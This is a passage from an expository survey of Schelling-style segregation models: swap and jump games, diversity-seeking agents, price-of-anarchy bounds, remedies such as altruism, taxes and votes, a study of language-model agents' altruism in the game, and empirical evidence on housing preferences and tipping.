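If the blue agents hold the centre, 120 agents are exposed in all. Each blue agent then has a neighbourhood of 21 that includes 10 blue agents, counting itself, which is slightly less than half. If it swapped with the red agent at the far end of a side street, it would be one of two, exactly half. The red agent is willing to swap because its only neighbour is red. The blue agent gains very little from the swap, but its ten old leaves lose their only unlike neighbour. No equilibrium has more than one blue agent in the centre, so at most 39 agents are exposed in equilibrium. For a fixed peak, Bilò and colleagues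 showed that the ratio of the best arrangement to the best equilibrium can grow as the square root of the number of agents.

### When agents want as much difference as possible

Agents may have no ideal mix and simply want neighbours unlike themselves. Li, Narayanan and colleagues (2025), in *Diversity-seeking swap games in networks*, defined three such preferences for any number of types:

- **Binary:** utility is 1 if at least one neighbour is of another type, and 0 otherwise.
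- **Difference-seeking:** utility is the number of neighbours of other types.
- **Variety-seeking:** utility is the number of other types among the neighbours.

With two types, the binary and variety-seeking preferences are the same. Under all three preferences, swapping eventually stops on every map, regular or not, because each swap reduces the number of same-type edges by at least two.

In the binary case, two agents trade only if neither has an unlike neighbour, and afterwards neither has a like neighbour. Two difference-seekers trade only if each gains an unlike neighbour, so each trade raises the number of mixed pairs by at least two. As with agents who count like neighbours, differences in degree don't matter.

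Suppose a red variety-seeker swaps places with a blue one. The red agent finds the same types at its new place as the blue agent did, except that blue may now count as another type, so it sees at most one more type than the blue agent saw. The same holds for the blue agent. Both can gain only if they had the same utility before the swap, each had a neighbour of its own type at its old place, and neither has one at its new place. Each place therefore loses at least one same-type edge.

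There are at most m/2 swaps, and the ten-agent tree poses no problem. If all agents have only unlike neighbours, no difference-seeker can gain by swapping. Such an arrangement with equally many agents of each type always exists if there are more types than any place has neighbours.

### How much diversity do these agents achieve?

Li and colleagues compared equilibria with the best arrangements on four measures. The first two are the degree of integration and the number of mixed pairs. The third, neighbourhood variety, is the average number of other types among an agent's neighbours. The fourth, evenness, is high when each agent's neighbours are spread equally over the types. It is the inverse of a sum to which an agent with four neighbours contributes 4 if they are of four types (1 + 1 + 1 + 1) and 16 if they are all of one type (4²).

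The bounds assume that the numbers of agents of each type differ by at most one. Without this assumption, the ratio can grow without limit. For large towns with k ≥ 3 types, the price of anarchy is as follows, where Δ and δ are the largest and smallest numbers of neighbours a place has.

| Measure | Binary | Difference-seeking | Variety-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of integration | k/(k − 1) | k/(k − 1) | k/(k − 1) |
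| Mixed pairs | Δk/(k − 1) | at most 2Δ/δ | at most Δk/(k − 1) |
| Neighbourhood variety | k | k | k |
| Evenness (regular graphs) | k | k | k |

The first row holds because two unexposed agents of different types always trade. At most one type can have unexposed agents at the end, so at least a share (k − 1)/k of the town is exposed, which is 90% with ten types. Under graded preferences, the worst case was k exposed agents in total.

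The number of mixed pairs depends more on what agents want. On a regular graph, difference-seekers reach at least half the best possible number, and nearly all of it if there are many more types than neighbours. With two types, the price of anarchy for mixed pairs is:

| Preference | Ring, two neighbours | Two-row strip, three neighbours | Wrapped grid, four neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary | 2 | 3 | 4 |
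| Difference-seeking | 3/2 | 3/2 | 5/3 |

Binary agents gain nothing from having more than one unlike neighbour, so the loss grows with the size of the neighbourhood. When there are three types, the loss for variety-seekers falls in between. Their ratio on the wrapped grid is 24/7, so the average agent in the worst equilibrium has about 1.17 unlike neighbours out of four, compared with 0.67 under binary preferences.

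### Stuck in spite of wanting diversity

A ring of 20 agents with binary preferences shows how trading can stop too early. The ten red and ten blue agents sit in the pattern R R B repeated five times, followed by five more blue agents.

Every red agent has one blue neighbour and utility 1. Four blue agents inside the long blue run have only blue neighbours and utility 0. They would gain by moving next to a red agent, but no red agent would gain from a swap, and swapping two blue agents changes nothing. Swapping therefore stops with 16 agents exposed and 10 of the 20 neighbouring pairs mixed, although strict alternation would expose every agent and mix every pair.

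Difference-seekers would keep swapping from this arrangement. The red agent on place 1 has one unlike neighbour and would have two in the middle of the blue run. The blue agent it replaces would go from none to one. Both gain from the swap, which breaks up the blue run.

With four types, agents can be stuck even if none of their neighbours are like them. Suppose four red and four blue agents alternate on one half of a ring, and four green and four yellow agents alternate on the other half:

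R B R B R B R B G Y G Y G Y G Y

All 16 agents are exposed and all 16 neighbouring pairs are mixed, so the arrangement is perfect for binary agents and difference-seekers. But 12 of the 16 agents see only one other type. If the ring repeated red, blue, green, yellow instead, every agent would see two. Variety-seekers can't reach that arrangement by swapping, because a red agent who moved between two yellow ones would still see only one other type. This is why the price of anarchy for neighbourhood variety and evenness can be as high as k even when integration is nearly complete.

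Li and colleagues found a similar result when they simulated all three games on a wrapped grid with two to nine types. They started some runs from random arrangements and others from the segregated outcome of swapping under graded preferences. Either way, trading removed most of the segregation, but evenness remained hard to achieve. Difference-seekers produced more integration and mixed pairs, while variety-seekers produced more neighbourhood variety and evenness.

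### When diversity-seekers jump

Variety-seekers who jump to empty places may never settle. Narayanan, Opatrny and colleagues (2025) found a loop of six jumps in *Variety-Seeking Jump Games on Graphs*, on a map where every place has three neighbours and three places are empty. A red agent with only blue neighbours jumps to a place beside two other types. Its departure leaves a blue agent with only green neighbours, so the blue agent jumps too, which leaves a green agent with only red neighbours. Once the green agent jumps, the red agent again has neighbours of only one other type and returns to its old place. The blue and green agents then return for the same reason.

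The first red agent leaves a place where all its neighbours are unlike it. A variety-seeker would never leave such a place in a swap, because the incoming agent would also have to gain. A jump involves no second agent, so it can reduce the number of mixed pairs.

Narayanan and colleagues proved that jumping does end in any of four cases:

- there are only two types
- exactly one place is empty
- no place has more than two neighbours
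- every place has three neighbours and two places are empty

With two types, an agent jumps only if it has no unlike neighbour and can get one. Its old neighbours are all of its own type, so none of them loses an unlike neighbour when it leaves, and social welfare rises with every jump. An equilibrium always exists on trees and on wrapped grids where each cell has four neighbours, though agents may not reach it.

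In general, the price of anarchy for welfare grows in proportion to the number of agents, but if all types are equally numerous, it grows in proportion to the number of types. For mixed pairs, it can grow with the number of agents even when types are equally numerous, unless the map is regular, in which case it grows with the number of neighbours. Narayanan and colleagues contrast this with the bounds for swaps, which are mostly milder. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because variety-seekers who swap can also lose a factor of k in welfare, and the swap bound for mixed pairs contains Δ, which can be almost as large as the town.

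Jumping does less harm if agents care about the share of unlike neighbours rather than the number of types. In *Diversity-seeking Jump Games in Networks* (2023), Narayanan and Sabbagh found that the price of anarchy for welfare falls towards 1 as the number of equally large types grows, whereas under graded preferences it rises with the number of types. The two games are not exact opposites, because an agent with no neighbours has utility 0 in both.

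Separate neighbourhoods also rule out loops for agents who want a larger share of the other type. In 2026, Alimi and colleagues proved this for the Bakers and Millers game, in which bakers want many millers per baker at their location and millers want the reverse. Suppose one location has five bakers and seven millers, and another has three of each. A baker who moves from the second to the first goes from 1 miller per baker to 7/6. The move raises the product of the numbers of possible colour patterns at the two locations from 792 × 20 = 15,840 to 1,716 × 10 = 17,160, whereas moves by agents seeking their own type lower it. Every profitable move in the game raises this product, so moving has to stop. The proof still works if each agent can use only certain locations, a case that earlier work had left open.

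## What would lead agents to a better arrangement?

A town can miss a better arrangement because it is too hard to compute which arrangement is better, or because the agents' incentives keep them from reaching it or staying there. These two problems need different remedies.

### Finding a good arrangement

When agents have graded preferences and the town is full, swapping on a regular graph reaches an equilibrium within m/2 swaps. But for a planner who can place the agents anywhere, finding the arrangement with the highest welfare is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every NP-complete problem. Bullinger, Suksompong and Voudouris (2020) proved this in *Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* using the clique problem and a map where every place has d neighbours, k agents are red and the rest are blue.

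1. The edges at the red agents' places have kd ends there in total.
2. An edge between two red agents accounts for two of these ends, and an edge between a red and a blue agent for one. The number of mixed pairs is therefore kd minus twice the number of red–red edges.
3. There are at most k(k − 1)/2 red–red edges, and the red agents reach this number only if their places are all joined to one another.

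With five red agents and eight neighbours per place, the best welfare is n − 5 if the map contains five places that are all joined to one another, and at most n − 5.5 if it doesn't. Anyone who could quickly compute the best welfare could therefore quickly solve the clique problem.

Deligkas, Eiben and Goldsmith (2022) proved in *The Parameterized Complexity of Welfare Guarantees in Schelling Segregation* that the problem is still NP-hard if every place has only three neighbours. They also found that it can be NP-hard with a single blue agent. In that case the difficulty must lie in choosing which places to leave empty, because in a full town the planner could try the blue agent in every place.

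Securing about half the best welfare is easy on any map. A random arrangement has the same average welfare on every map as on a regular graph, because the chance that a given neighbour is of the other type doesn't depend on how many neighbours an agent has. With r red and b blue agents, this average is

n − 2rb/(n − 1),

which is never below n/2 − 1, while no arrangement can have a welfare above n.

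To guarantee at least this average, the planner can fill the places one at a time. For each place, the planner calculates the average welfare over all ways of filling the remaining places, once with a red agent in this place and once with a blue one, and chooses the colour with the higher average. This average never falls from one step to the next, and once the town is full it equals the actual welfare. On the star with 98 red and two blue agents, a planner who starts at the centre would find an average welfare of 97.98 with a red agent there and 1.01 with a blue one. The planner would therefore choose red and avoid the bad equilibrium described earlier.

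The planner can also give every agent a neighbour of its own type if every place has at least two neighbours and each type has at least two agents. Bullinger and colleagues proved that such an arrangement then exists and that a planner can find one in polynomial time.

### Arrangements that nobody can improve without a loss to someone

An arrangement is Pareto optimal if no other arrangement would make some agents better off and none worse off. Swap equilibria aren't always Pareto optimal. In the three-type town, everybody would gain from a rotation that pairwise swaps cannot achieve. But Pareto optimality doesn't guarantee high welfare. The star with a blue agent in the centre is Pareto optimal because putting a red agent there would leave both blue agents with utility 0, even though all 98 red agents would gain.

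When there are equal numbers of each type, a swap equilibrium loses at most about half the best possible welfare, but a Pareto-optimal arrangement can lose much more. Bullinger and colleagues describe a map with two sides, where every place neighbours all the places on the other side and none on its own. Suppose each side has 50 places, with one red and 49 blue agents on the left and one blue and 49 red agents on the right. This arrangement is Pareto optimal, but the two lone agents have utility 0.98 and the other 98 have 0.02, so total welfare is 3.92. If each side held 25 agents of each colour, everyone would have 0.5 and welfare would be 50.

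The first arrangement is nevertheless Pareto optimal. If a blue agent on the left swapped with a red agent on the right, each would go from 0.02 to 0.96, but the two lone agents would drop from 0.98 to 0.96. The swap is therefore not a Pareto improvement, but the swap rule doesn't require the lone agents' consent, so the other two would swap anyway.

### Why selfish agents leave the best arrangement

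Even if a planner finds a good arrangement, agents may not stay in it. On a regular graph with graded preferences, they will leave it only for a better one, because every profitable swap raises welfare. On other maps, profitable swaps can lower welfare, as they did for the 42 agents on the tree.

A swap that benefits the agents who make it can still lower welfare, because it also affects their neighbours. In the typeless game that Deligkas and colleagues studied, agents care only about how many neighbours they have, so a swap doesn't change anyone else's utility. Every profitable swap therefore raises welfare on any map.

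In *Competition between collective and individual dynamics*, Grauwin, Bertin and colleagues (2009) asked how far agents must take others into account to reach the best arrangement. Their agents are all of one type and move between blocks of flats instead of swapping. They care about their block's density ρ, the share of its flats that are occupied. Utility rises linearly from 0 in an empty block to 1 in a half-full one, then falls linearly to m in a full one.

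At each step, chance picks an agent and an empty flat in another block. Let Δu be the change in the agent's own utility if it moves, and ΔU the change in social welfare. The agent weighs up

C = Δu + α(ΔU − Δu)

and moves with probability 1/(1 + e^(−C/T)), which is Zhang's log-linear rule with T = 1/β. The altruism weight α is 0 for a selfish agent and 1 for one who cares only about the total. The results below are for T close to 0, where agents almost never make mistakes.

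Over time, the agents maximise a quantity that none of them has in mind:

α × (social welfare) + (1 − α) × L.

L is the sum of the utilities that agents would have on arrival if each block filled up one agent at a time. When an agent jumps to another block, the old block's sum loses the utility of the latest arrival and the new block's sum gains the utility of a new one, so L changes by exactly the mover's own gain. L differs from welfare because it ignores how later arrivals affect the agents already there.

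### Selfish agents with m = 0.5

Suppose half the flats in the city are occupied and m is 0.5, so utility is 2ρ up to a density of one-half and 3/2 − ρ above it. The best arrangement has every block half full and gives everyone utility 1.

In that arrangement, the utility of successive arrivals rises evenly from 0 to 1, so L is 0.5 per agent. Agents can raise L by leaving some blocks and crowding into others, because each newcomer to a block that is already half full adds more than 0.5. For occupied blocks with a density ρ of at least one-half, L per agent is

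3/2 − ρ/2 − 3/(8ρ).

*Effective Free Energy for Individual Dynamics* (Grauwin, Hunt and colleagues, 2011) calculates that selfish agents settle at a block density of ρ = √0.75, or about 0.87. About 58% of the blocks then hold all the agents, and the rest are empty. Each agent has a utility of 0.63, although 1 was possible. In a simulation with 36 blocks of 100 flats, selfish agents gathered in 20 blocks with an average density of 0.9.

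A single bad move can start this. If an agent leaves a block with 50 of its 100 flats occupied, the 49 who remain each have utility 0.98. Any of them would have 0.99 after joining another half-full block, so a second agent leaves. This lowers the utility of those who remain to 0.96, and the block empties faster and faster.

### Why partial altruism is enough

When m = 0.5 and α is at most 0.5, the density of the occupied blocks satisfies ρ² = 3(1 − α)/(4(1 + α)). The table shows how the city changes.

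| Altruism weight α | Density of occupied blocks | Share of blocks occupied | Utility per agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.87 | 58% | 0.63 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 | 64% | 0.72 |
| 0.2 | 0.71 | 71% | 0.79 |
| 0.3 | 0.64 | 79% | 0.86 |
| 0.4 | 0.57 | 88% | 0.93 |
| 0.5 or more | 0.50 | 100% | 1 |

In general, the best arrangement returns at α = 1/(3 − 2m). This threshold is 1/3 if a full block is as bad as an empty one, and it approaches 1 as agents mind crowding less. If m is above 2/3, a little altruism has no effect. At m = 0.8, for example, selfish agents fill their blocks completely, and nothing changes until α reaches 0.2.

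Economists would usually expect α = 1 to be necessary, because an agent takes full account of the harm it does to others only at that value. Grauwin and colleagues called the lower threshold surprising and left it for further study, but their formula suggests an explanation. With m = 0.5, raising the density of occupied blocks slightly above one-half, by 0.01, raises L by about 0.01 per agent and lowers actual utility by 0.01 per agent. These effects cancel at α = 0.5, and at any higher α the loss in utility outweighs the gain in L. Agents can therefore prefer the best arrangement to all others with much less than full altruism, although they need full altruism to judge every move by its effect on welfare.

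The weight α can also represent a tax rate. A planner could charge selfish movers a share α of the harm they do to others, and pay them the same share of any benefit. In *Dynamic models of residential segregation*, Grauwin, Goffette-Nagot and Jensen (2009) simulated this tax with two types of agents who move to empty places on a grid with eight neighbours. The agents have the lopsided preference from Zhang's model, with utility m when all their neighbours are like them. A tax of one-fifth of the harm was enough to reduce segregation and raise utility for m between 0.4 and 0.7.

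Such a tax requires the planner to know how each move affects every neighbour. The team therefore also tried a vote, in which a newcomer needs the support of a majority of the four agents nearest to its new place. With m = 0.5, voting broke up the segregation in a town that started out divided. If a red agent moves into the green area by mistake, it votes for the next red agent who wants to join it. Agents in mixed areas also vote against newcomers who would make those areas less mixed.

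The vote also worked when each agent had 44 neighbours and only the nearest four voted, provided the voters sometimes decided for unrelated reasons. When they almost never did, the town formed stripes in which agents had more unlike neighbours than like ones. Welfare fell because the voters served their own interests at the expense of neighbours who had no vote.

### A few altruists among many egoists

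In *Giant catalytic effect of altruists in Schelling's segregation model*, Jensen, Matreux and colleagues (2018) added a few complete altruists instead of making everyone slightly altruistic. The altruists move only if this raises social welfare, while the other agents are egoists, who move only if they gain themselves. The city again has one type of agent who jumps between blocks, now with m = 0 and 40% of the flats occupied. Without altruists, the egoists end up at a density of 0.71 and a utility of 0.59.

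Altruists leave the crowded blocks because this benefits everyone who stays, and they gather in one sparsely occupied block. Egoists in the crowded blocks follow once this block becomes more attractive than their own. When the block is half full, further arrivals would do harm, so the altruists move on to another sparse block and the process repeats.

The altruists can bring everyone to utility 1 if there are enough of them to half fill one block. In a city of 100 blocks with 200 flats each, that is 100 altruists among 8,000 agents. With fewer than about 58, their block never becomes attractive enough and nothing changes. The number needed doesn't depend on the number of blocks, so altruists can be a tiny share of a large city's agents. Jensen and colleagues warn against applying this directly to real towns, where people anticipate one another's behaviour and disagree about what is best.

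The result also depends on which blocks agents can move between. *Intriguing effects of underlying star topology in Schelling's model with blocks* (Su, Xiong and Zhang, 2020) used the same preference and density but connected the outer blocks only through a central one. With only egoists, average utility was close to 1. Each additional altruist lowered it, down to about 0.8 when everyone was altruistic. The central block soon becomes more than half full. An altruist in a sparse outer block stays put rather than make the central block more crowded, while egoists pass through it to better-filled outer blocks.

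### Language models that choose their own trade-off

In these models, the researchers set the degree of altruism. Li, Jia and Zhao (2025), in *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society*, let language models choose it. They placed 225 agents in nine blocks with room for 50 each and gave them the preference with m = 0.5, so the best arrangement has 25 agents in every block. All agents in a run used the same model. The researchers prompted the agents to consider both their own utility and the total, without specifying how to weigh the two. In some runs, the agents could also post anonymous messages on a shared board and like one another's posts.

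A run ended when at least 90% of the agents had stayed put for three rounds. The table shows the final welfare as a share of the best possible and the share of moves that raised total welfare without benefiting the mover.

| Model | Welfare, no board | Welfare, with board | Altruistic moves, no board | Altruistic moves, with board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 0.856 | 0.934 | 0.3% | 2.7% |
| o3-mini | 0.856 | 0.857 | 0% | 0% |
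| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.935 | 0.944 | 0% | 22.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 1 | 1 | 31.2% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1 | 1 | 51.9% | 53.8% |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 1 | 1 | 53.8% | 63.6% |

Three models reached the best arrangement with or without the board. Among the others, the board clearly helped o1-mini, whose agents' most popular message was a call for everyone to keep densities balanced by staying put. It did almost nothing for o3-mini. Without the board, more than half of o3-mini's moves lowered the total but left the mover no worse off.

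Li and colleagues conclude that some models are inherently altruistic and others egoistic by default. The pattern held across three versions of the prompt, but all the agents had instructions to consider the total, so the differences may partly reflect how each model interpreted those instructions. The percentages may also rest on very few moves. For example, Gemini-2.5-pro's 53.8% equals 7 out of 13. Another 38.5% of its moves, which equals 5 out of 13, benefited both the mover and the total. Newer models have since overtaken all six.

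### Changing the neighbourhoods instead of the agents

A planner can also improve the neighbourhoods without making the agents less selfish. In *Cities at Play*, Gairing, Vetta and Zhao (2026) studied selfish agents of one type who move individually between neighbourhoods. Each neighbourhood has its own concave utility curve, which may rise and then fall as the population grows.

Improving one neighbourhood carelessly can make everyone much worse off. If two equally attractive neighbourhoods each hold half the population, and this is the ideal number, everyone has utility 1. When the planner makes one of them slightly better, a few people move there. The other neighbourhood becomes emptier and less attractive, so more people leave, until everybody lives in the improved neighbourhood and it is so crowded that utility is close to 0. A small investment in the abandoned neighbourhood can restore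 the balance.

Gairing and colleagues found that a planner who invests in the right neighbourhoods can guarantee at least a small share ε of the best possible welfare in every equilibrium. The investment keeps utility in each chosen neighbourhood at or above the same share of its peak, even when the neighbourhood is nearly empty or completely full. In any equilibrium, a chosen neighbourhood is either full, so all its residents have at least this minimum, or has room, so nobody elsewhere would accept less.

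The cost of an improvement is the area between the old and new utility curves. To guarantee a fraction ε of the peak utility, the planner has to fill a gap whose height is at most ε times the peak and whose width is at most ε times the neighbourhood's capacity. The cost therefore shrinks with ε², and is at most 0.81ε² times the best possible welfare. For example, guaranteeing 10% of that welfare costs at most 0.81% of it. In some cities, every plan costs at least about 0.12ε² times the best possible welfare.

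This is well worth the cost for a city in a disastrous equilibrium, but not for one that is doing moderately badly. The selfish agents with m = 0.5 already have 63% of the best possible welfare, and under the theorem, guaranteeing only that much could cost up to 33% of the best possible welfare.

### Which remedies work for swaps?

These studies of altruism, taxes, votes and investment all let agents jump to empty locations. For swaps, the firmest result is for graded preferences on regular graphs, where a planner can guarantee about half the maximum welfare and later swaps can only increase it.

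On such maps, occasional mistakes also help in the long run. Two traders' joint gain is proportional to the number of same-type edges their swap adds, so under Zhang's log-linear swap rule, when mistakes are rare, the town spends most of its time in the arrangements with the highest welfare. Mistakes hurt agents who prefer an even mix, because they lead those agents into segregation. But finding the best arrangement is NP-hard, so mistakes are unlikely to lead the town to it quickly on every map.

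A tax can work for swaps between agents who like an even mix, as an extension of Zhang's formula shows. In Zhang's model, where utility is Z with an even mix and M with only like neighbours, the traders' side payments ignore the neighbours. Suppose the traders must also pay a share α of the harm they do to their neighbours, or receive the same share of any benefit. With 2n neighbours per agent, the long run then favours arrangements with a high value of

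α × (social welfare) − (1 − α) × (M/2n) × (number of mixed pairs).

An evenly mixed town has n/2 mixed pairs per agent, so its value per agent is αZ − (1 − α)M/4. Two large solid blocks have almost no mixed pairs, and their value per agent is about αM. The even mix has the higher value if α is above M/(4Z − 3M), which is 0.2 for Z = 1 and M = 0.5. No other arrangement can have a higher value than both, because the utility curve has straight sides.

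The tax is better at preserving a mixed town than at restoring one. At α = 0.25 and β = 10, the swaps that start to break up a checkerboard pattern would happen about once in 1,800 chances instead of half the time. Two agents deep inside opposite blocks would trade places about once in 150 chances, compared with once in 22,000 without a tax. But the swap still leaves them worse off after tax, so a divided town could take a long time to mix.

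It is less clear whether the other remedies would work for swaps. Jensen's altruists rely on sparse blocks that they can enter alone, but in a full town they would need partners willing to take their places. Guaranteeing a minimum utility in one neighbourhood helps people elsewhere only because they can move there when it has room. If every place is occupied, an agent who wants to move in must find a resident who wants to leave, but the guarantee gives residents a reason to stay.

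## How well does the model describe people, and what do language-model agents do in it?

Schelling's model shows that mild preferences can segregate a town, but not that they segregated any particular city, because other causes can produce the same pattern. Suppose a law confined red agents to one half of a wrapped grid and blue agents to the other, and was later repealed. If agents have graded preferences, the two solid blocks are a swap equilibrium, so no agents trade places after the repeal. The town looks just like one in which the agents sorted themselves.

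*Modelling Complexity for Policy* (2013) describes the model as a counter-example to the view that segregation must come from strong prejudice, and says it led policymakers in Chicago to focus less on prejudice as a cause. *Modeling Social Systems* (2025) objects to that kind of use. It calls the model an exploration of what could happen, and warns that presenting it as the explanation of segregation in the United States plays down systemic racism. The objection seems right. The model shows that segregation can arise without strong prejudice, but this is not evidence against prejudice in a city where there are other reasons to suspect it.

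### What people say they want

Zhang's swap model draws on the General Social Survey, a long-running series of interviews with American adults. In the 1982 round, 55% of black respondents preferred an even mix. Zhang also cites the 1990 and 1996 rounds, which asked all respondents, most of them white, about living where half their neighbours were black. Over 60% were in favour or neutral. This is hard to interpret because someone who is neutral in an interview may still choose a whiter area when buying a house.

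Few black residents lived in evenly mixed neighbourhoods in Chicago, Washington and other metropolitan areas. The table gives the share who did in the 1990 census for all eight areas that Zhang lists, again counting neighbourhoods that were 40% to 60% black as evenly mixed.

| Metropolitan area | Share of black residents |
|---|---|
| Buffalo | 2.5% |
| Detroit | 2.6% |
| Milwaukee | 2.7% |
| Chicago | 2.9% |
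| Cleveland | 3.0% |
| Baltimore | 3.8% |
| St. Louis | 4.2% |
| Washington | 6.0% |

A neighbourhood here is a census tract, which usually has 3,000 to 8,000 residents, while Zhang's agents look at no more than 12 neighbours. A tract with separate black and white streets would count as evenly mixed even if hardly anyone lived next door to someone of the other group.

More detailed surveys show that black and white respondents prefer different racial mixes. *Neighborhood Choice and Neighborhood Change* (Bruch and Mare, 2006) summarises studies in which most white respondents would not accept a neighbourhood more than 20% black, while most black respondents preferred one at least 50% black. *Tipping and the Dynamics of Segregation* (Card, Mas and Rothstein, 2008) cites Clark (1991) among the evidence that white people prefer a minority share of around 10% and strongly avoid shares above 25%.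 Clark argued that measured preferences look much like those Schelling assumed. *Understanding the Social Context of the Schelling Segregation Model* (Clark and Fossett, 2008) concluded that seemingly mild preferences for similar neighbours can contribute strongly to segregation in cities with several ethnic groups.

Bruch and Mare described the shape of these preferences more exactly by fitting curves to answers from the 1976 Detroit Area Study. *Neighborhood Chance and Neighborhood Change* (van de Rijt, Siegel and Macy, 2008) published the formulas, which give the following scores.

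| Share of own group | 0 | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White respondents | 0 | 1.9 | 5.5 | 11.0 | 18.4 |
| Black respondents | 0 | 5.4 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 1.3 |

If one home scores s points higher than another, a person is e^s times as likely to choose it. These curves imply that a white respondent is about 245 times as likely to pick a three-quarters white area as an evenly mixed one, and that a black respondent is about four times as likely to pick an evenly mixed area as a three-quarters black one.

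The white curve resembles a graded preference, and the black curve has a single peak, at 52%. Most theorems in earlier sections assume that both types share one preference, but here the two groups' preferences differ. In Zhang's examples, an all-like neighbourhood has 50% or 60% of the utility of the ideal mix, while on the black curve it has only 18%. But the curves describe answers to hypothetical questions, and people may act differently when they move.

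### Do people respond in steps or gradually?

Neither curve has a threshold, and Bruch and Mare asked whether Schelling's result survives without one. They simulated a 500 × 500 grid with 15% of the places empty, equal numbers of black and white agents, and 24 places around each agent. An agent moved to a vacancy with probability proportional to

e^(β × desirability).

Desirability was the agent's utility under either a threshold preference with τ = 1/2 or a graded preference. Bruch and Mare reported high segregation only with threshold preferences. Because survey respondents showed graded preferences, Bruch and Mare concluded that racial preferences alone might not explain the segregation of American cities.

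Bruch and Mare's article won several prizes, but its main result came from a programming error. Van de Rijt and colleagues wrote their own program twice, in different languages and with different programmers, and got matching results that contradicted the published ones. Graded preferences led to integration only when β was very low. At β = 1, an agent with the threshold preference and equal numbers of good and bad vacancies would pick a bad one 27% of the time. Above β = 3, both preferences produced a level of segregation that Bruch and Mare had called high.

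A town with just two neighbourhoods shows why β matters. Let m be the share of white agents who live in the first neighbourhood, and suppose that an equal share of black agents live in the second. If agents have graded preferences, the next value of m is

e^(βm) / (e^(βm) + e^(β(1 − m))).

When the town is close to an even mix, each round multiplies the distance from m = 1/2 by β/2. A small imbalance therefore shrinks if β is below 2, leaving the town mixed, and grows if β is above 2. At β = 3, the town settles with 93% of each group in its own neighbourhood.

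In their reply, *Preferences and Pathways to Segregation*, Bruch and Mare (2008) corrected the error and accepted that realistic preferences can produce high segregation, but maintained that the shape of the preference still matters. When β is below about 5, thresholds produce more segregation than graded preferences do. If a few agents stray into the other group's area, graded preferences make the area slightly more attractive to others like them, but under a threshold it remains as unacceptable as before. At high β, both kinds of preference lead to the same level of segregation, though graded preferences reach it sooner.

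The two teams also disagreed about agents who like diversity. Van de Rijt and colleagues found that such agents segregate more if they respond to small changes in the mix, provided their preference is strong enough. Bruch and Mare replied that this result depends on a preference curve that peaks sharply at one-half and favours one's own group. On such a curve, a single newcomer makes an ideal neighbourhood less desirable. The black respondents in Detroit were more flexible, since at least 85% were willing to live in areas anywhere from 29% to 86% white.

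Bruch and Mare then simulated towns using answers from the 1992 Detroit survey. They measured segregation by the index of dissimilarity, which is the share of either group that would have to move for every area to have the same mix. The index was high when each group had its own preferences, very high when both had white respondents' preferences, and only about 0.1 when both had black respondents' preferences.

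This seriously qualifies the claim that a town can segregate even if everyone prefers mixing. Zhang's proof holds for its particular curve, with unlimited time and rare mistakes, but people who accept a wide range of mixed areas may stay mixed for any practical length of time. However, these agents moved to vacancies, and nobody seems to have run the same test with swaps.

### Tipping in real neighbourhoods

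Card and colleagues looked for tipping in census data on about 40,000 tracts in more than 100 American metropolitan areas. For each city and decade, they searched for the minority share at which white population growth dropped most clearly. They could have found a drop this way by chance, so they located the tipping point using two-thirds of the tracts and measured the drop in the remaining third.

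| Decade | Average tipping point (minority share) | Drop in white population growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1970–1980 | 11.9% | 12 points |
| 1980–1990 | 13.5% | 14 points |
| 1990–2000 | 14.5% | 7 points |

The drop is a percentage of the tract's initial population, after controls for income, unemployment and housing. Tipping points were higher in cities where white residents had more tolerant attitudes. Easterly (2005) had concluded from the same data that neighbourhoods change smoothly. Not every city tips, and Card and colleagues found no clear break in Pittsburgh in the 1980s.

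Their theory adds prices to Schelling's idea. Suppose a neighbourhood has a fixed number of identical homes, and m is the minority share in per cent. As m rises, fewer homes are left for white households, so those who remain are the ones willing to pay most. But white households also like the area less. Suppose the least keen remaining white household would pay up to 1000 + 10m − 0.5m² dollars a month, and the least keen minority household would pay up to A − 2m, where A measures minority demand.

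1. If A is 1,000, the neighbourhood is all white. At 1,050, the two bids are equal at a minority share of 5.4%, and this mix is stable.
2. At 1,072, the stable share is 12%. Any further rise in A means that minority households outbid white ones at every share, so the neighbourhood goes all the way to 100%.
3. If A falls back to 1,050 after the minority share has passed 18.6%, the change continues anyway.

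Rents rise gradually from $1,000 to $1,048 as the neighbourhood approaches its tipping point, and they do not jump at that point. This matches the data, in which neither rents nor house prices changed abruptly.

Mixed neighbourhoods below the tipping point can thus stay mixed instead of becoming all white or all minority. In a follow-up, Card and the same co-authors found that tracts below that point attracted both white and minority residents.

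### When people play the model

Experiments can assign people preferences and test whether they behave as the model assumes. In *Sequential versus Simultaneous Schelling Models* (2011), Benito, Brañas-Garza and colleagues had volunteers play Schelling's game. The players ended up segregated whether they moved in turn or all at once, and charging them for moving did not prevent it.

Tsvetkova, Nilsson and colleagues (2016), in *An Experimental Study of Segregation Mechanisms*, ran four games with high-school students. Rewards for similar neighbours led to segregation, while rewards for different neighbours or a diverse neighbourhood prevented it. The students kept moving while their scores were below the best possible, but they did not consistently choose the best available place, so the patterns differed from those in simulations. In both experiments the researchers set the rewards, so the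 results are evidence about how people pursue a preference, not about which preferences they have.

### Is a swap like a house sale?

Zhang describes the swap model as working as if a central agency knew who wanted to move and which two agents might trade. Housing markets don't need such an agency, because a seller doesn't have to want the buyer's old home. One household sells to a second, which sells its old home to a third, and so on.

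If such a chain closes in a full town with two types, as many places turn from red to blue as from blue to red, so red–blue swaps could produce the same map. But those swaps might not be profitable, because each household in the chain compares its own old and new homes, and two households paired by a modeller may not want each other's places. In the deadlocked town with three types, a chain of three sales would carry out the rotation that no two agents could arrange. Some swap equilibria would therefore not survive in a market.

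Prices partly serve the same function as the side payments in Zhang's model, but they also make income matter. A household that would gain a lot from a move can lose the home to a richer one that would gain less. In *Price and Prejudice*, Dorn (2008) considers the lack of prices and expectations a key limitation of Schelling's tipping model and adds both, along with a distinction between renters and owners. Swaps describe renters poorly because renters have no house to sell.

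Bruch and Mare note that the model also omits discrimination by estate agents and lenders, and the possibility that people who avoid minority areas are really avoiding poverty. Discrimination blocks some moves that both parties want. Blocking moves, like allowing only neighbours to swap, preserves every existing equilibrium and can add new ones. A town can then stay segregated even if the moves its residents preferred would have integrated it.

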